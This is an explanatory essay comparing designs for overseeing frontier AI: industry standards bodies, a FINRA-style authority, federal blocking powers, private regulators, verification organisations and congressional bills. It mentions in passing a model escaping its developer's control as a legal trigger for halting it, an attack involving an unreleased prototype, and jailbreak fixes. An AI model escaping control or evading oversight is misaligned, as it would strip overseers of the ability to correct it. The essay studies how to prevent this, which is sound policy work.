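Another useful safeguard is to specify results instead of methods. A code that lists approved materials has to change before anyone can use a new material, whereas a limit on smoke and heat lets plastic compete with steel. Likewise, an AI standard could limit how often a model gives dangerous answers without requiring a particular kind of filter.

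Companies can still sincerely believe that their own way of building a product is the safest. A balanced committee with outside experts is more likely to notice this bias.

### Are the leading laboratories forming a cartel?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, thinks history is about to repeat itself. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's essay, he accused the leading American companies of seeking "a cartel by any other name". He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to a few dominant companies writing them while also deciding how fast the technology advances.

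Gomez draws on the history of credit ratings. In 1975, American regulators officially recognised three rating agencies without publishing criteria for others to qualify. They recognised four more over the next 25 years, but mergers brought the number back to three, and those three went on to give top ratings to risky mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. This history is a good warning about official evaluators whose income depends on the companies they rate, but it is less relevant to tests that anyone can run.

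The word "cartel" fits some of the companies' plans better than others. Competitors that agree to produce less are doing what cartels do, whatever their reasons, so the word is a fair warning about a private agreement to pace AI development. But members of a standards body can adopt the same test and still compete with each other. In September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on such a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

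Cohere's safety framework came last in SaferAI's assessment, so strict common standards would probably burden it more than Anthropic. That gives Gomez, Cohere's CEO, a reason to oppose such standards, but it also makes Cohere the sort of competitor they could shut out. He told an investment summit that solutions should come from the public and governments in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

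Developers of open-weight models worry about standards they can't meet. Suppose a standard requires companies to fix any serious jailbreak within 48 hours. No open-weight developer could comply, because it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. The rule may be justified for dangerous models, but it would exclude every open model, even one too weak to cause serious harm. A fairer standard would first require measuring how much dangerous help a model gives after someone has removed its safeguards.

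Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed a letter in defence of open-weight models in July 2026 (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley’s defence of open AI models*), so the industry doesn't divide neatly into closed incumbents and open challengers. The signatories wanted targeted rules against the unauthorised copying of American models instead of restrictions on open ones (BetaKit, *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*).

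Common tests can also help newcomers. Without a respected test, a cautious bank may buy from a famous company because it can't judge an unknown developer's model. With one, the unknown developer can show the bank how its model performs. In *Taking Standards Seriously*, Mueller and Yoo (2026) favour voluntary standards developed through open processes with many kinds of participant. They call this a "second-best" approach for a world where ideal governance is unattainable.

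This reply depends on the process being open in practice. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that AI companies also play a large part in designing and promoting AI evaluations. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends giving governments and civil society a place in the process and making the results enforceable.

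Expensive tests can also put small developers at a disadvantage. A $2 million test takes 0.02% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 2% for one with $100 million. A consortium could charge according to company size, or let small developers skip expensive tests for abilities their models plainly lack.

The best evidence of unfairness would come from comparing models that are equally dangerous by some independent measure. If members' models pass the common test more often than equally dangerous models from outsiders, the test probably favours the members who wrote it. But this would be hard to prove because there are so few frontier models. If 9 out of 10 models from members passed, compared with 5 out of 10 from outsiders, a gap at least that large in the members' favour would still occur by chance about 7% of the time with a fair test.

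Investigators should therefore also look at the drafting process. The cartel charge would be weaker if large members had accepted rules that delayed their own products, and if outsiders had won some arguments and appeals. It would be stronger if members had rejected cheaper tests that worked equally well, or kept changing the requirements just as a competitor was about to meet them.

The best evidence of companies' motives for a slowdown would be how they used the extra time. Their stated motive would be believable if they moved staff and computing power into safety research and resumed work once they had met published conditions. Gomez's word for them would be accurate if they cut research spending, raised prices and kept extending the pause while safety work made no progress.

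## Who should run and enforce a standards body for advanced AI?

Who runs a standards body strongly affects whether its standards protect the public or mainly protect the companies that write them. Several American proposals in 2026 were based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices US stockbrokers. In July, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar watchdog for AI models, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose the FINRA model for a body of their own.

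### How does FINRA work?

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but its power comes from federal law. Firms that trade securities for the American public generally have to join. Its more than 3,000 member firms fund it through fees. Its board has more public members than industry members.

FINRA drafts rules for brokers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, has to approve nearly all of them before they take effect. FINRA's examiners then inspect the firms. If they find serious violations, FINRA's lawyers can bring a case before a panel, which usually includes people from the industry. The panel can fine a firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal to another FINRA body, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In 2021, FINRA ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million in compensation to customers.

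Compulsory membership prevents free-riding, since a firm can't escape the rules by staying out. It also makes expulsion a serious penalty. A broker that FINRA expels has to stop dealing with the public, whereas a chemical company can keep making chemicals after it leaves its trade association.

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court limited FINRA's power to expel members. FINRA had decided to expel Alpine, a broker in Utah, for practices that included charging customers a $5,000 monthly account fee. While Alpine appealed, FINRA accused it of continuing to break the rules and opened a faster proceeding to expel it immediately. The court ruled that FINRA couldn't expel Alpine this way before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Most lesser penalties are put on hold while the SEC considers an appeal, but an expulsion takes effect at once, so Alpine could have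 gone out of business before any government official looked at its case. The court thought this probably gave a private organisation too much government power.

The ruling was preliminary, and it left open Alpine's broader claim that FINRA's whole structure is unconstitutional. But under its reasoning, if the law required developers to join an AI standards body, a government agency would probably have to review any decision to shut a developer down before it took effect. That review could take too long if a model were already causing harm, so an agency would need its own power to order an emergency halt. The ruling is less of a problem for a voluntary body because a company can survive without belonging to it, but that also gives the body less power over companies.

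FINRA's critics disagree about what is wrong with it, but some think it is too lenient. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA's own 2009 review concluded that the organization had received credible warnings about Allen Stanford's investment fraud years before it collapsed.

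Others think FINRA is accountable to nobody. Hester Peirce, who later became an SEC commissioner, argued in 2015 that FINRA is no longer really a self-regulator, because the industry doesn't control it, yet it escapes many of the checks on government agencies. For example, it doesn't have to answer freedom-of-information requests. Both complaints can be true, and an AI body that copied FINRA could easily inherit both problems.

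### What did Demis Hassabis propose?

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test models up to 30 days before release. Most of its board members would be independent of the AI companies. Participation would be voluntary for developers at first and mandatory later.

A voluntary body could begin within months, hire staff, and find out which tests work before legislators fix anything in law. Moving to the compulsory stage is harder because only a government can bring it about. Legislators may decide that they don't need to act if the voluntary stage goes well, or that the idea doesn't work if it goes badly.

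Thirty days is a plausible length for a test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap between a leading laboratory's model releases at about two months. If six laboratories each released a model every two months and each test took 30 days, the body would have about three models in testing at any time, which a permanent staff could manage. But a month is too short for slow experiments, such as the laboratory trials that Anthropic couldn't finish before its next models arrived.

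A check before release would also have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which involved a prototype that OpenAI had not released. Preventing such harm would require someone to examine a model before its developer deploys it internally.

### What would the planned Standards Authority do?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic tentatively call their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body is intended to set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

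| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory | Voluntary, then compulsory | Voluntary |
| Board | More public than industry members | Mostly independent | Not announced |
| Main job | Writes and enforces rules for brokers | Tests models before release | Writes standards for tests, incident reports and auditors |
| Government's part | Approves rules and reviews penalties | Eventually makes developers take part | None |

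Stan reports that the companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The companies are therefore only partly to blame for the lack of oversight. But without it, the Authority is missing the feature that makes FINRA work. It would write rules and rely on companies to follow them voluntarily.

The companies have not said whether the Authority would run tests itself or only write standards for tests run by others. They also haven't said which models and dangers it would cover, or what it could do to a company that ignored it. Its working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive. Such a leader might persuade more developers to join, but couldn't force them to comply.

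The best argument for the Authority is that its work is needed and it could start soon, with people who know how frontier models work. The White House has given the companies behind its voluntary Accord until 31 December to hire auditors, but they have no common standard for choosing them. However, the companies may hire their auditors before the Authority opens.

The standards body's most likely failure is that its founders write standards they already meet, then certify the auditors who will confirm that they comply. This could happen even if everyone acts in good faith, because the industry has what Senator Adam Schiff called a "collective action problem" in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A tougher standard would cost the founders money without slowing a competitor that hadn't joined.

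### A federal agency with the power to block models

A government agency could enforce standards on a company without its consent. It can also demand documents and see classified intelligence about who might misuse a model. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* suggests that the Commerce Department's testing centre could hold back dangerous models and let safer ones through.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for legal powers of this kind. In June, he called for mandatory third-party testing after President Trump asked developers to submit models voluntarily, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). By October, Anthropic was showing members of Congress a draft bill that would let the government block some models.

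The power in that draft is narrow. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes several conditions that officials would have to satisfy:

- There must be a foreseeable and imminent danger that the model will kill or badly hurt over 50 people, or do damage worth over $1 billion.
- The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.
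- The Commerce Department must persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the halt. No other agency could suspend a model.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident AI companies have disclosed has caused damage on that scale. Officials would therefore have to rely on a forecast, which the company's lawyers would dispute. The attack on Hugging Face would count only if officials could show that something far worse was imminent.

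In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi accused Anthropic of worrying more that officials would enforce rules against it than about whether they could enforce rules against everyone. The draft bill would override some state laws.

But Anthropic has had good reason to fear officials. In June, the Trump administration used export controls to force the company's two most advanced models off the market for nearly three weeks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration has created a de facto licensing system in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers Anthropic's draft weaker than a rival House bill, but he thinks weaker emergency powers might make sense to someone who doesn't trust the president to use them responsibly.

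A president can also do harm by refusing to use such powers. In September, Trump called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under a president with that view, an agency might never block anything. Political interference, in either direction, is therefore the most likely way for a federal agency to fail.

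Congress could let the agency halt a model for ten days on its own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer. That would allow a fast response while limiting how long an official could punish a company for political reasons. A judge would not protect against the opposite problem. Terms of office that outlast a presidency might help with that, though courts have been making it easier for presidents to remove agency heads.

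### Should private regulators compete?

Some people who distrust both the companies and the government would rather have several private regulators. Dean Ball, who later helped to write Trump's AI Action Plan, proposed one version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers, and developers that chose to take part would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. If the government withdrew a body's licence, the developers it had certified would lose that protection.

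Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a compulsory version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can deliver them. Every developer must buy regulation from one of these firms.

Competition could make regulation better as well as cheaper. A private regulator can pay engineers what a laboratory would and replace an outdated test within weeks. If it imposes pointless paperwork, its clients can move to a rival that achieves the same safety with less trouble. Officials only have to judge whether each regulator's clients are safe, so they don't have to become experts in testing models.

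Judging how well a regulator prevents accidents is feasible when they are common but very hard when they are rare disasters. Suppose the developers under a strict regulator have a combined 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and those under a lenient one have a 2% chance. The strict regulator has a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster for five years, and the lenient one has a 90% chance. Most of the time, officials would see two perfect records and could not tell which regulator was twice as dangerous. Developers would probably know, and some would choose the lenient one.

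There are also too few customers for a healthy market. If a dozen frontier developers split evenly among four regulators, each regulator would have three clients and would lose a third of them if one left. The most likely failure is that regulators would go easy on developers to keep them as clients. To prevent that, the government would have to inspect how the regulators work as well as their results, so it would need some of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to make unnecessary.

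### What is an independent verification organisation?

Independent verification organisations, a more limited kind of private body, have made the most progress in American law. They are licensed groups of experts that check whether an AI system meets requirements someone else has set. They don't decide what happens to a company whose system fails the check.

| State | What the law does |
|---|---|
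| Illinois | Requires yearly outside audits of large frontier developers' catastrophic risks from 2028 |
| California | Lets organisations apply for official status, but doesn't require any developer to use them |
| Connecticut | Sets up a pilot with up to five organisations; companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases |
| Virginia | Orders a study of whether such organisations would be useful |

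All four laws date from 2026, and only the Illinois law requires frontier developers to do anything. Connecticut's law gives companies a mild form of the legal advantage that Ball proposed.

Kalkar and colleagues would separate these roles further, with one body deciding which organisations qualify, another writing the standards, and a neutral arbitrator settling disputes about access. An assessor's findings would be evidence for regulators, courts and insurers, who would decide how to respond. Assessors could also report "insufficient evidence", so a company couldn't pass by hiding relevant documents. That option would be valuable because OpenAI's current assessors depend heavily on its approval.

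Kalkar and colleagues also object that nearly all the American laws and bills focus on frontier developers and catastrophes. A company might use the same model to write emails and to decide whom it hires, and only the hiring decision may need an independent check. That is a good argument for eventually assessing how organisations use AI. However, they acknowledge that there are few qualified evaluators and that many have close ties to the laboratories, so assessing every risky use at once would leave very few evaluators for each. Frontier models seem a sensible place to start, since a mistake in one can affect everyone who builds on it.

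Splitting the work among so many bodies makes it harder for any one company to control the result, but everyone can more easily assume that someone else will act. The most likely failure is an accurate report that nobody acts on. For example, there was plenty of data about near-collisions in the airspace near Washington before the 2025 crash.

### Who should pay the assessors?

Developers mostly choose their own assessors today, and some also pay them. Credit rating agencies worked on similar terms before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could take its securities to another, so the agencies had a reason to be generous.

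Even honest assessors can produce misleading results if companies can shop around. Suppose a model should fail, but each assessor independently has a 20% chance of passing it by mistake. If the company is assigned one assessor, the model has a 20% chance of passing. If the company can hire three and publish only the best result, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%.

Anthropic's draft bill would let laboratories pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the outcome. That rule would prevent crude bribes, but evaluators would still know that a harsh report might lose them next year's contract.

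Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund instead. Developers would pay sliding-scale fees based on the expected cost of evaluating their models. A separately managed fund administrator would then choose an assessor for each job. A company could object to an assessor with a conflict of interest or the wrong skills, but couldn't pick a more lenient one. The fund would pay the assessor for completing stages of the work, regardless of the results. It would also hold a reserve for repeat tests that neither the company nor the original assessor could veto.

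| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Credit ratings before 2008 | The company that pays | Leniency wins repeat business |
| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The regulator or the firm; the firm pays | The regulator has to know when to ask for one |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about users' posts | Trustees have to agree before a member's contract ends; Meta pays into a trust | Meta can stop adding money |
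| Proposed AI fund | A fund administrator | Needs a law and several new institutions |

Kalkar and colleagues model the fund's compulsory fees on those of the American board that oversees company auditors. But those fees pay for the board, while public companies still hire and pay their own auditors. A fund that chose the assessors would therefore go well beyond what American law requires in accounting. The Food and Drug Administration is a closer precedent, since drug companies pay for its reviews without choosing the reviewers.

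Four members of the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation wrote the proposal, so they have a professional interest in a well-funded market for evaluation, but their argument about incentives is sound. There are so few frontier developers that an assessor who offends one could lose much of its business. A shared fund would remove most of the pressure to please developers. The assessor would still have to please the fund's administrator, so the administrator needs a board that developers don't control.

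### Where do the bills in Congress fit?

Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws. This is a sharp change from September, when *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have overridden them.

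| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Representative Don Beyer | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| How the government controls release | It can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Each advanced model needs approval first | It can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |
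| Closest design | Federal agency | Federal licensing with private assessors | Private assessors with an agency behind them |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before developers used them internally, so it is the only one that clearly addresses the danger behind the Hugging Face attack. The regulator could also limit how fast a company increases its models' abilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would give companies a lawful way to slow down together.

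The Act would place heavy demands on a new agency, which would need enough skilled staff to station some inside every major laboratory. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, during which a laboratory that releases a model every two months would release nine. The commerce secretary could, however, issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

FRONTIER would be easier to staff, but its checks may not come often enough. The July version required assessments every six months, so the same laboratory could release three models between assessments. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) used the same thresholds as Anthropic's later draft ($1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured) but covered more kinds of weapons. Trahan announced changes in November but had not released the full text by the end of the month,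 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

MONITOR may be the best compromise in theory. Private assessors would supply expertise that the government lacks, and a company couldn't release an advanced model without official approval. But MONITOR would also depend more on officials' good judgment than the other proposals would, because officials could delay a model simply by doing nothing.

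None of the three bills is close to becoming law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain. Trump, who would have to sign it, has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

### How do the designs compare?

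These ratings are judgments, and many of them depend on details that nobody has settled.

| Design | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Power to punish | Reach over foreign developers | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned Standards Authority | Low | High | Fast | Very weak | Only those that join | Founders write standards they already meet |
| Hassabis's body | Fairly high | High | Fast to start | Weak until a law backs it | Only those that join, until a law backs it | It never becomes compulsory |
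| Federal agency | High from companies, low from politicians | Hard to recruit | Slow to make rules, quick to halt a model | Strong | Those that do business in America | Political interference |
| Competing private regulators | Moderate | High | Fast | Moderate | Those that need a certificate | Regulators attract clients by being lenient |
| Verification organisations with a pooled fund | High | Good, but evaluators are scarce | Moderate | None of their own | Those that must submit to a check | Nobody acts on the findings |

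Combining the designs makes sense because those with the most expertise and speed have little power to punish, while the most powerful one would struggle to hire experts. Companies and researchers could develop the tests, assessors paid from a common fund could run them, and an agency could decide whether to block a model, subject to review by a judge. Nuclear operators have a similar arrangement, with a private institute that knows the plants well and a regulator that can close them.

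The drawback of a combination is that every extra institution takes time to build. If Congress can pass only one part soon, an emergency power to halt a model would probably do the most good. Companies can set up tests and hire assessors without a law, but they can't legally force one another to stop. Their voluntary work would also matter more if an official could act on a bad result.

All the designs have limited power over foreign developers. A law could require a Chinese company to get a licence before selling access to its model in the United States, and could forbid American cloud providers from hosting an unlicensed one. These rules would do much more to protect Americans from unsafe products than from determined attackers, because they couldn't stop someone in another country from downloading the model's weights and using them to attack an American hospital.

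On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, as Stan notes in the article on the planned Authority. Until they agree on such oversight, tests may be easier to apply across borders than penalties. A developer in Beijing is unlikely to let an American official decide when it can release a model, but it might run a good published test for its own reasons, especially if customers elsewhere ask for the score.
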